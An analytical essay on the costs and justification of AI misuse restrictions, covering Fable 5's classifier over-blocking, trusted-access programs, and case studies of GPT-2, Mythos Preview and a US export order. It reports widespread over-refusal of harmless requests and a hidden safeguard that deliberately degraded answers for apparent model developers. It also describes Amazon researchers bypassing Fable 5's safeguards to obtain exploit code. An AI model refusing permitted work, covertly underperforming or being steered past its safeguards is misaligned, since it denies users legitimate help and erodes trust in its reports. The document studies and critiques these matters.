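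Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to block many harmless requests by mistake. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company chose to frustrate legitimate biology users because misuse could be catastrophic and a broad block let it release the model sooner to everyone else. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune (2026) at the launch that some harmless requests would probably be blocked at first.

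Some of the mistakes involved plainly harmless prompts. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes Mike Famulare, a disease modeler at an institute that belongs to the Gates Foundation. He reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". The article also quotes an immunologist who found that the word "cancer" triggered the classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered it too. The engineer Addy Osmani lost access to Fable 5 while working on a statistics calculator for clinical trial data.

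Security workers had similar trouble. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* that Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Another user could not get help editing a résumé for a job in application security.

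### The safety margin

Many of these mistakes follow from a deliberate choice. A classifier can only estimate how harmful a request is, so if the developer sets the blocking threshold exactly where the danger begins, some dangerous requests will look safe enough to get through. The developer can catch more of them by lowering the threshold, which also blocks a band of requests that are very likely harmless. Anthropic calls this band the **safety margin**. In a post on cybersecurity, it says it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. It acknowledges that the margin may block ordinary defensive work such as debugging, installing security patches and studying logs after a break-in.

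Whether a wide margin is worthwhile depends heavily on *c*, the cost of each mistake. In the invented catastrophe example, a restriction that stopped half of the added harm prevented $10 million of harm a year per attacker. If a wider margin raised that share from 50 to 60 percent, it would prevent another $2 million a year per attacker, or $10 million for five attackers. That would justify 10 million more mistakes a year at $1 each, but only 10,000 if each mistake cost a researcher $1,000 of work. A student who asks about protein loses almost nothing by reading the weaker model's answer, but a scientist designing a drug may lose much more.

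Anthropic blocks some legitimate work on purpose, so reducing mistakes will not help everyone. It counts a block as a false positive only if the request falls outside the subjects it means to restrict. A vaccine researcher who asks about growing a virus is harmless, but her request is within those subjects, so by Anthropic's definition the classifier is right to block it. The company could cut its false-positive rate to zero and still block every professional virologist who asks about restricted subjects. A needs assessment should count the vaccine researcher among the users harmed, because she loses the help whether or not the block is classed as a mistake.

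### Why the average hides the people most affected

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Most users are not biologists or security workers, so this average is a poor measure of how often the safeguards trigger for people whose work resembles an attacker's. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Share |
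|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists and security workers | 30,000 | 28,500 | 95% |
| Everyone else | 970,000 | 9,700 | 1% |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **38,200** | **3.8%** |

In this example, the overall fallback rate is well below 5 percent, yet the model is close to useless for specialist work. Specialist sessions make up 3 percent of all sessions but three quarters of those with a fallback. A developer that wants to know how much a restriction hinders legitimate users should publish the rate for each profession, or at least for each subject.

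The 5 percent also includes fallbacks that were correct. Claburn asked Anthropic how many of its refusals were mistaken and got no immediate answer. But most of the flagged sessions were probably harmless, because so few users are attackers.

Outside testers came closer to measuring the rate for each subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collects results from several of them.

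| Test or tester | Material | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of economically useful tasks | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Test questions are not a random sample of what professionals ask, so a working biologist's rate might have been lower than 100 percent. But people wrote these questions to test models, so almost none can have come from an attacker. The range from 8 to nearly 100 percent is about what one would expect if the classifier mostly reacted to the subject of the question.

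Vals AI also measured how much the fallback helped. On graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, but 56 percent when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37 percent of the questions, and Opus 4.8 answered many of those correctly. The fallback thus prevented most of the loss in accuracy on exam questions. But only Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically, so companies that built Fable 5 into their own software got refusals unless they had set up the fallback themselves.

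The weaker substitute model is less useful for research. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's ideas in molecular biology to those of Opus models about 80 percent of the time. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty.

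### What the August rewrite changed

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a more precise biology classifier. The classifier's "constitution" is a list of rules that separates allowed requests from restricted ones. Anthropic's staff rewrote it to include more detailed descriptions of harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent.

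People who wanted to understand a lab result or learn biology, and doctors with clinical questions, gained the most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to a weaker model, and Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If 90 percent of the original fallbacks came from patients and students, a developer could cut total fallbacks by 85 percent without helping any researchers.

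Anthropic has used the 85 percent figure for two different quantities. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduces the next version of the model, applies it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which leaves out professional research. The figure also comes from Anthropic's own testing, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that detectors can flag far more harmless prompts from real users than from a test set.

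For cybersecurity, Anthropic estimated that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, would see about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of the improvement came from a rule change: Anthropic now let the model look for flaws in software, but not write code that exploits them, and penetration testing remained blocked. The rule change helps defenders just as much as a more accurate classifier would, but crediting the whole 60 percent to better detection would overestimate how well the classifier now distinguishes attackers from defenders.

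Biology researchers did benefit from a better fallback. By August, the blocked questions were going to Opus 5, a newer model that was stronger in biology than Opus 4.8. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5, which was stronger again, with biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5 answers questions that are restricted on Opus 5.5. The same restriction therefore applies to more models as they improve.

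### Other costs

A classifier's mistake can affect more than one answer. Once Claude has switched to a weaker model, it stays on that model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, and if they do, the original request may trigger the classifier again. The classifiers for Opus 5 and 5.5 also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user didn't write can cause a block. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some Fable 5 sessions stopped mid-task. Such an interruption is annoying in a chat but could waste hours of an agent's work.

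When the biology classifier blocks a request to Opus 5.5 before the model has answered, Anthropic still charges the user for that request, and charges separately for the weaker model's reply. This is meant to make it expensive for attackers to probe the safeguards. Anthropic does not give its false-positive rates, but says they are lowest in the categories where it charges.

The remaining costs are harder to put in dollars.

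- **Privacy.** Anthropic required all customers of Fable 5, including businesses, to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Staff could use these records to detect attacks spread over many requests, and also to find false positives. With Fable 5.1, the company began to exempt eligible business customers while it prepared a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud servers.
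- **Staff and computing.** Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many kinds of request. That is about half a working year for one person, which is small for a large AI company. Retraining the classifiers took several weeks. Understanding AI reports that a newer design has greatly reduced the computing cost of screening.
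- **Delay.** Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5 in June, so the public waited about two months while the company built safeguards. Most of the people who waited had no interest in biology or hacking.
- **Slower defense.** When a US export order took Fable 5 offline in June, about 100 security leaders objected that losing it would weaken defenders, as Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports. A classifier that blocks a defender's work has a similar effect on a smaller scale.

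Restrictions also made outside evaluation harder. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions. Others could not easily tell which model had answered, since Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log. In biology, refusals make some newer models score lower than older ones from the same developer, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. A reader could take the lower scores as a sign that the danger had fallen. This matters for a needs assessment because most outsiders cannot test the unrestricted model, so they cannot check whether it gives attackers the uplift that the restriction is meant to prevent.

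Fable 5 also had a hidden restriction that gave worse answers to anyone who appeared to be developing an advanced language model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers were furious, partly because anyone who got a bad answer could wonder whether it was deliberate. Within days the company told Fortune (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff" and that it would make the safeguard visible. Secrecy may make a safeguard harder for attackers to get around, but users cannot report mistakes they don't know about, so the developer loses its best source of evidence on *f*.

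### Trusted access

Trusted access can help specialists without weakening the safeguards for everyone else. Anthropic has gone further with it in cybersecurity than in biology. By June 2, 2026, it had admitted about 200 organizations to its Mythos program, including 150 new ones from 15 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). They worked in fields such as power, health care and communications, and some maintained code that many other programs use. This choice makes sense if the aim is to protect potential victims, because fixing one flaw in widely used code can protect millions of people. But these organizations account for only a tiny part of the world's security workforce.

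Security workers at other organizations can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the restrictions on certain Opus and Sonnet models for defensive work. The program did not yet include Mythos models when Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, and it does not include Opus 5.5. OpenAI also gives only vetted researchers, governments and companies unrestricted access to its most capable models for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

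Biologists have waited longer. In June, Anthropic wrote that some biomedical researchers would be able to join a program "in the coming weeks". When it later offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, it still limited those in biology and chemistry to Opus models. By then it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, run in partnership with the US government, but it did not say how many. When Fable 5.1 launched, only a set of US organizations had access to Mythos 5.1. A university laboratory in Brazil or Kenya therefore could not use Mythos 5.1, however harmless its work.

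The program is for organizations that do legitimate life science research, so it suits drug companies and large universities better than independent researchers. For a small company, the application may also take more time than the model would save.

Vetting can confirm where someone works but not what they intend. The Army scientist whom the FBI blames for the anthrax letters would probably have passed, and a trained insider like him may get more practical use from a model's advice than a novice. Attackers could also steal a vetted organization's credentials, as they have stolen ordinary API keys.

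These are reasons to keep some monitoring of vetted users, but they do not defeat the case for vetting. Attackers are probably much rarer among researchers whose employers vouch for them than among anonymous people asking about dangerous viruses, and the developer knows whom to investigate if something goes wrong. Admitting 10,000 virologists would restore much of the scientific benefit lost to the restriction while giving relatively few additional people access to the model.

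### Signals from an account's history

Anthropic also uses "account trust signals" to reduce false positives on Opus 5 and 5.5. It does not explain them in detail, but a developer could, for example, apply a narrower safety margin to an account that a hospital has used for ordinary medical questions for two years. Users would not have to apply, and an independent researcher could benefit as much as a professor.

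A user's history is weak evidence about the most capable attackers. A scientist in a state weapons program may have a long record of ordinary research, and criminals can buy or steal old accounts. New users have no record. Account signals also work best when the developer keeps data, which conflicts with the privacy that many businesses want.

Account signals are good enough grounds for allowing a nurse's or programmer's requests that fall within the safety margin, since those requests are very likely harmless anyway. For professional virology, a developer has better reason to ask who the person is and what the work is for.

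### Did the broad block help everyone else?

Anthropic's main defense of the broad block is that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by "weeks or months". On this view, the same block that gave a biologist a worse answer in June let millions of other people use the model sooner.

The defense is strong as an argument against delay. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 was an additional option, and Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms. A biologist whom the classifier sent to Opus 4.8 got the model she would have used if Anthropic had released nothing. She may have lost some time and patience, but little else, while a programmer gained a much better model.

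Launching Fable 5 before the improved classifier was ready gave other users at most about six extra weeks with the model. The classifier arrived in August, 59 days after the launch, and the export order kept the model offline for at least about two weeks of that time. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported its return on July 1. The six-week estimate assumes that Anthropic could have finished the classifier just as quickly without a public launch. It might have taken longer, since complaints from real users helped reveal the classifier's errors.

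However, Anthropic could have run the June classifier on a few thousand questions from school textbooks before launch, which might have delayed the release by a week rather than months. This would probably have found many mistakes like the one Understanding AI encountered the day after the launch, when its question about protein triggered a downgrade. The same question got a normal answer by the time the article came out, which suggests that the company could correct such mistakes within days. Testing might have spared a large number of people a pointless block, but it would not have helped professional researchers, whose requests are hard to tell apart from an attacker's.

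The argument also gets weaker with time. It explains why Anthropic released a restricted model in June, but not why professional biology should stay restricted months later. By then, the restricted model should be compared with a version of Fable that answers researchers' questions. Justifying the continued block requires evidence that an attacker would gain substantially more from Fable than from Opus 5, which answers biology questions without a fallback. Anthropic concluded from its capability assessments that Fable 5 could provide significant uplift. Outside researchers could test this by giving trained biologists the same harmless but demanding laboratory project, with unrestricted Fable for half of them and Opus 5 for the rest. The difference in their results would be evidence of how much help the restriction withholds from skilled attackers and from scientists.

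## Three restrictions compared with the need claimed for them

Developers and governments usually say why a restriction is needed when they impose it, but few people later check whether the need was real. Three well-documented cases allow at least a partial check: OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic's decision to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the US export order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. For each case, the questions are what problem the restriction addressed, who the attackers were, what showed that they wanted the model's help, whether they could get that help elsewhere, and what happened afterwards.

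| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the restriction | OpenAI | Anthropic | US government |
| Dates | February to November 2019 | From April 2026 | June 12 to 30, 2026 |
| Problem claimed | Mass-produced deceptive text | Faster and easier hacking | A way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| Attackers feared | Propagandists and spammers | Criminals and hostile states | Foreign militaries and spies |
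| Who kept access | Everyone, to smaller versions | Selected organizations | Nobody for the first two weeks |

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing in fluent English. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, the company feared that people would use the full version to generate convincing misinformation. It therefore released only a small version at first, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

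Nobody outside OpenAI had GPT-2 when the company decided to withhold it, so there could be no record of misuse. But there was good evidence that propagandists existed. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, a February 2019 essay, noted that disinformation campaigns had damaged democracy even without such tools. This supports withholding the model, since plenty of people wanted to deceive the public, but it also weakens the case, since they were already succeeding and a text generator might not have added much.

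OpenAI spent the next nine months collecting evidence with outside partners, and much of this work resembles a needs assessment. They first studied potential victims. In research at Cornell University, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would. A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute then retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Because researchers did the retraining, the result shows that extremists could misuse the model but not that any extremist wanted to.

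OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. In November, it reported finding some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code for this or done it. It described these findings as "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

The staged release made this search more informative than it would have been for a model nobody could use. The smaller versions were freely available without safeguards, so the masking effect was weaker. The 774-million version was also a good stand-in for the full model. On a ten-point credibility scale, readers gave its text 6.72 and the full model's text 6.91, whereas the 355-million version scored 6.07. If propagandists had no use for the 774-million version, they probably would not have had much use for the full model, which scored 0.19 points higher.

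But OpenAI could not detect misuse well. It could not see what people did with downloaded copies, and GPT-2's text was hard to recognize. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, and GPT-2 wrote one in every 1,000 posts on a website, only about 2 percent of the flagged posts would be GPT-2's. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. Attackers also had only three months to adopt the 774-million-parameter version before OpenAI released the full one, and OpenAI never said how much misuse would have stopped that release.

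Attackers could soon get similar models elsewhere. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger language models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a full staged release, so in its last few months the restriction was mostly practice for later models. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had told MIT Technology Review that the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed "you have to generate [your own] evidence". Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Both had a point, since practice can be worth a delay of a few months but is a different justification from the danger OpenAI had announced.

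OpenAI identified a real kind of misuse several years early. In November 2019, it predicted that people would be more likely to misuse text generators as their output became more reliable and coherent. Criminals now use language models for spam and romance fraud, as Hughes and colleagues found on the forums, and covert influence operations use ChatGPT to write posts in bulk. The demand already existed in 2019, but GPT-2 was probably too erratic to meet it, since a spammer who has to discard half of the model's output may do better with a template.

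There therefore seems to have been no need to restrict GPT-2, at least at that time. OpenAI may also have mistaken the cause of harm from political propaganda. Its own later investigations suggest that the reach of an operation's accounts matters more than its supply of text, and restricting a text generator does not reduce that reach.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it was too good at hacking for a general release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model to 12 launch partners, all American technology or financial firms, through a program called Project Glasswing, and then to about 40 more companies. The partners were to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers could find them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to this work.

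The evidence of demand from attackers was much stronger for the Mythos Preview restriction than for GPT-2's. Anthropic had already banned hundreds of accounts for cyber misuse, and state-sponsored Chinese hackers had used Claude for spying. The attacker in Google's May 2026 case had probably used AI to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). That attacker almost certainly did not have access to Mythos Preview, so the case shows that attackers wanted this kind of help and could get some of it elsewhere.

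The remaining question is how much more an attacker could have done with Mythos Preview than with other models. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence. The review distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it. An attacker has to do both to use an unknown flaw.

To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend among earlier models since the start of 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Skeptics who had argued that the two models were equally good relied mostly on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored too close to the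 maximum to show a difference. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also describes a step up over earlier models in a field that was already improving rapidly. In one of the institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once.

Finding flaws is harder to judge. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. Mythos Preview may have been better at finding them, or the organizations may have searched harder because Anthropic was paying. The startup AISLE claims that some small open-weight models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. In curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had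 already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world. Attackers have much easier targets, and Mythos Preview might find far more flaws in software that nobody has checked.

To separate the model's skill from the money spent on the search, someone could give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same unaudited code, then count the real flaws each finds. If the older model found nearly as many, withholding Mythos Preview would have done little to keep those flaws from attackers who could pay for the search.

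Even then, the restriction could be useful, because attackers must exploit a flaw as well as find it. If older models were already good at finding flaws, exploiting them was the harder step, and Mythos Preview was clearly better at that. Attackers also don't always need to find the flaw themselves, because a company that publishes a patch for its software reveals where the flaw was. Anyone who can write an exploit can then attack customers who have not installed the patch. Epoch AI expects that wide access to a model like Mythos Preview would force companies to install patches much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

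The need therefore seems to have been real for exploiting flaws but only partly real for finding them, since attackers could get much of that help from other models. The need was also temporary, because other models would reach Mythos Preview's April level in about November 2026 if they keep to the trend, or between July 2026 and May 2027 if Epoch AI's interval is right. The restriction gave defenders a head start until roughly then. Its value depends on how many flaws they repaired in that time and how many defenders outside the program had to wait.

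Anthropic later found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many attacks the restriction prevented, because attackers may have done nearly as much damage with the less guarded models they kept using.

### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding on June 11. The next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model, according to a source close to the company. At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in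 the United States and its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anyone comparing this order with the need for it has to piece that need together from press reports. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the government had still offered no official explanation six days later. The department cited powers over technology that could reach a foreign military or spy agency. Members of Congress from both parties asked the department what analysis it had done beforehand and whether these models could do anything that others could not, questions a needs assessment would have answered.

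Officials did give reasons to journalists and on social media. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, and he rejected the company's view that the bypass was minor. Tom's Hardware summarizes his argument as being that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, an administration official said that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos' level.

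Both arguments rely on the bypass having given people access to the abilities that set Mythos apart. If it did, the government had good reason to act quickly, since Anthropic itself had called those abilities too dangerous to release. If it only got Fable 5 to do what other models would do anyway, the underlying model's strength was irrelevant.

**The reported link to China.** The most alarming claim was that attackers had already used the bypass. In *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, Nolan (2026) writes that the news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used it. But the Semafor article, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), as updated the evening before, cites one unnamed person who said that officials suspected a China-linked group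 of having gained access to Mythos. It does not say that the group used Amazon's bypass, and it notes that nobody had explained which organization this was, how it got in, or how the White House knew. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the order.

Two days later, The Washington Post reported a possible explanation for the suspicion. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that were to receive Mythos, then learned that about 50 more had been added, including a South Korean telephone company that they suspected of ties to China. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concludes that this company was the group in Semafor's story. If so, Anthropic had given the "China-linked group" access, and the group had not broken in or bypassed anything.

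Wired later identified the company as SK Telecom. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the company had seven employees in China and about $1.9 million of revenue there in 2024, although its parent group has large Chinese interests. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reports that SK Telecom said there was "no basis" for linking it with China. Anthropic had cut off the company's access, at the government's request, days before the order. The government may have secret evidence of something worse, but nothing in the public record shows that an attacker used the bypass.

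**Whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere.** Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when the company gave them the tasks in Amazon's report. Every model the company tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass gave attackers almost no help that they couldn't get from other models.

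Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who has advised on international export controls, read a copy of the report that Anthropic gave her. She judged that it showed ordinary defensive work and that the government's response was far out of proportion. She and dozens of other specialists signed an open letter saying that AI models had been finding flaws and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since 2025. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that models of the Mythos class are "quite good" at this but "not uniquely good". That understates Mythos's own ability, given Epoch AI's results on exploits, but it seems right about the bypass, which was the subject of the order.

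Officials could still defend the pause by arguing that the first bypass matters more as a warning of others to come than for what it unlocks. Amazon found this one in only two days, and a later one might have unlocked everything Mythos can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million people each lost $1 of value a day while Fable 5 was offline, and that a disastrous cyberattack would do $100 billion of damage. The 18-day order would then have cost $180 million, and it would have broken even if it lowered the chance of such an attack by about one in 550. An official who had just learned that the safeguards could fail might think a reduction of that size plausible.

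The way the order ended counts against this defense. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of attempts. The classifier does little about bypasses that nobody has found yet, so if those were the worry, the government had much the same reason to keep the models offline on June 30 as on June 12. Anthropic had also told officials before the order that other companies' models could do the same things. Government testers could probably have checked that claim within a day, while Anthropic's models stayed online or during a much shorter pause.

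Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and federal testers and the National Security Agency rejected its first changes as inadequate, a US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. The settlement also affected legitimate users, because the new classifier wrongly flags routine coding and debugging more often.

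Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its first criterion is effectively uplift, meaning how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. By Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's bypass would have scored near the bottom on this criterion, so an agreed scale might have prevented the shutdown.

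The order seems to have addressed two different worries, and the claimed need was mistaken in a different way for each. If the worry was the bypass, the need lay in a different population, because attackers who wanted this help could get it from many models that the order didn't cover. If the worry was foreign access to Mythos, Anthropic had already dealt with the one known case by cutting off SK Telecom. The second worry would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, and why American organizations got it back first.

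### Why a quiet outcome proves so little

No disaster followed any of the three restrictions, but we would expect that whether the safeguards worked or were unnecessary. The table uses invented numbers to show how little a year without known misuse helps distinguish these explanations. Before a restriction begins, an analyst thinks it equally likely that no attackers want the model's help and that attackers want it but the safeguard will stop them. She thinks it less likely that attackers will get through. After a year without known misuse, she updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each probability by the chance of such a year under that explanation and rescaling the three to total 100 percent.

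| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a quiet year if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers want the help | 40% | 100% | 51% |
| Attackers want it, and the safeguard stops them | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Attackers want it and get past the safeguard | 20% | 10% | 3% |

The quiet year nearly rules out a failed safeguard, but it barely changes the analyst's odds between a wasted safeguard and a successful one, which began even. More quiet years would shift those odds only slowly, and not at all if a successful safeguard stopped every attacker.

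A short quiet period is even weaker evidence. By the rule of three, 18 days without a serious attack are consistent with a true rate of up to one attack every six days, or about 60 a year. Nobody can therefore conclude from a quiet June that the export order prevented attacks, or that it was unnecessary. The stronger evidence against the order is that other models could do the same things. That evidence would be just as strong if someone had used a different model to carry out a major attack during those 18 days.

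Telling the two explanations apart requires observing what attackers do without the safeguard. GPT-2 came closest to this, because anyone could download a version nearly as convincing as the one OpenAI was withholding. The lack of reported misuse of that version is some evidence, though imperfect, that the full model was not dangerous. GPT-5.5 is a poorer comparison for Mythos Preview because it was weaker at writing exploits. Skeptics noted that its public launch had not led to a catastrophe, but that doesn't show what attackers would have done with the stronger model.

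Even the arrival of equally capable open-weight models might not show whether restricting Mythos Preview was necessary. If attackers then did little damage, the danger may always have been small, or Glasswing's partners may have used their head start to repair the flaws that attackers would have exploited. Companies can help distinguish these explanations by recording attempts to exploit flaws they have already fixed. If attackers with later models often tried to exploit flaws that the partners had found and repaired first, the head start prevented real attacks. If almost nobody tried, Anthropic could have released the model sooner at little risk from those flaws.

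## Whether evidence of misuse must come first

Developers and governments can rarely tell from the results of a restriction whether it was necessary, so they have to decide beforehand what evidence to require. They could wait until attackers have misused a model, or restrict it as soon as it could help attackers, even if none have appeared. Almost all current rules on severe harm take the second approach. Critics object that this lets people restrict useful technology because of attackers who may not exist.

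### What triggers a restriction today

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections each ability requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability if it can measure the ability and describe a plausible path from it to such harm. Older tools must also be unable to cause the harm in the same way, and the harm must be either immediate or beyond repair.

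OpenAI then sets thresholds. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training who is trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then add safeguards before release, whether or not it has evidence that any such novice exists. In a footnote, it says that experience with past models is an important guide to existing risks, but that new risks may call for safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

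Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds that combine a model's ability with a type of attacker. One threshold is a model that significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Another is a model that can replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps only hundreds of people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. These thresholds specify whose uplift to test but set no minimum number of attackers. The policy has no threshold for cyber misuse, although Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview three months earlier because of its hacking ability.

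Google also starts from what a model can do, but it gives observed misuse a clearer role. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), once a model reaches a threshold, the company considers how often people have tried to misuse models of that kind. If the data suggest few attempts, the safeguards "would not have to be so strong". This is the closest any of the three companies comes to a needs assessment. But Google gives no figure for "few", and the masking effect could mislead it, since earlier safeguards may have deterred attackers from trying. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk also criticizes the company for relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

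The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories sort risks into tiers defined mainly by what a model can do. In a post about its own compliance, OpenAI (2026) lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks. Signatories don't have to wait for misuse before they estimate a risk, but they monitor their models after release and report serious incidents, so observed misuse can change the estimate.

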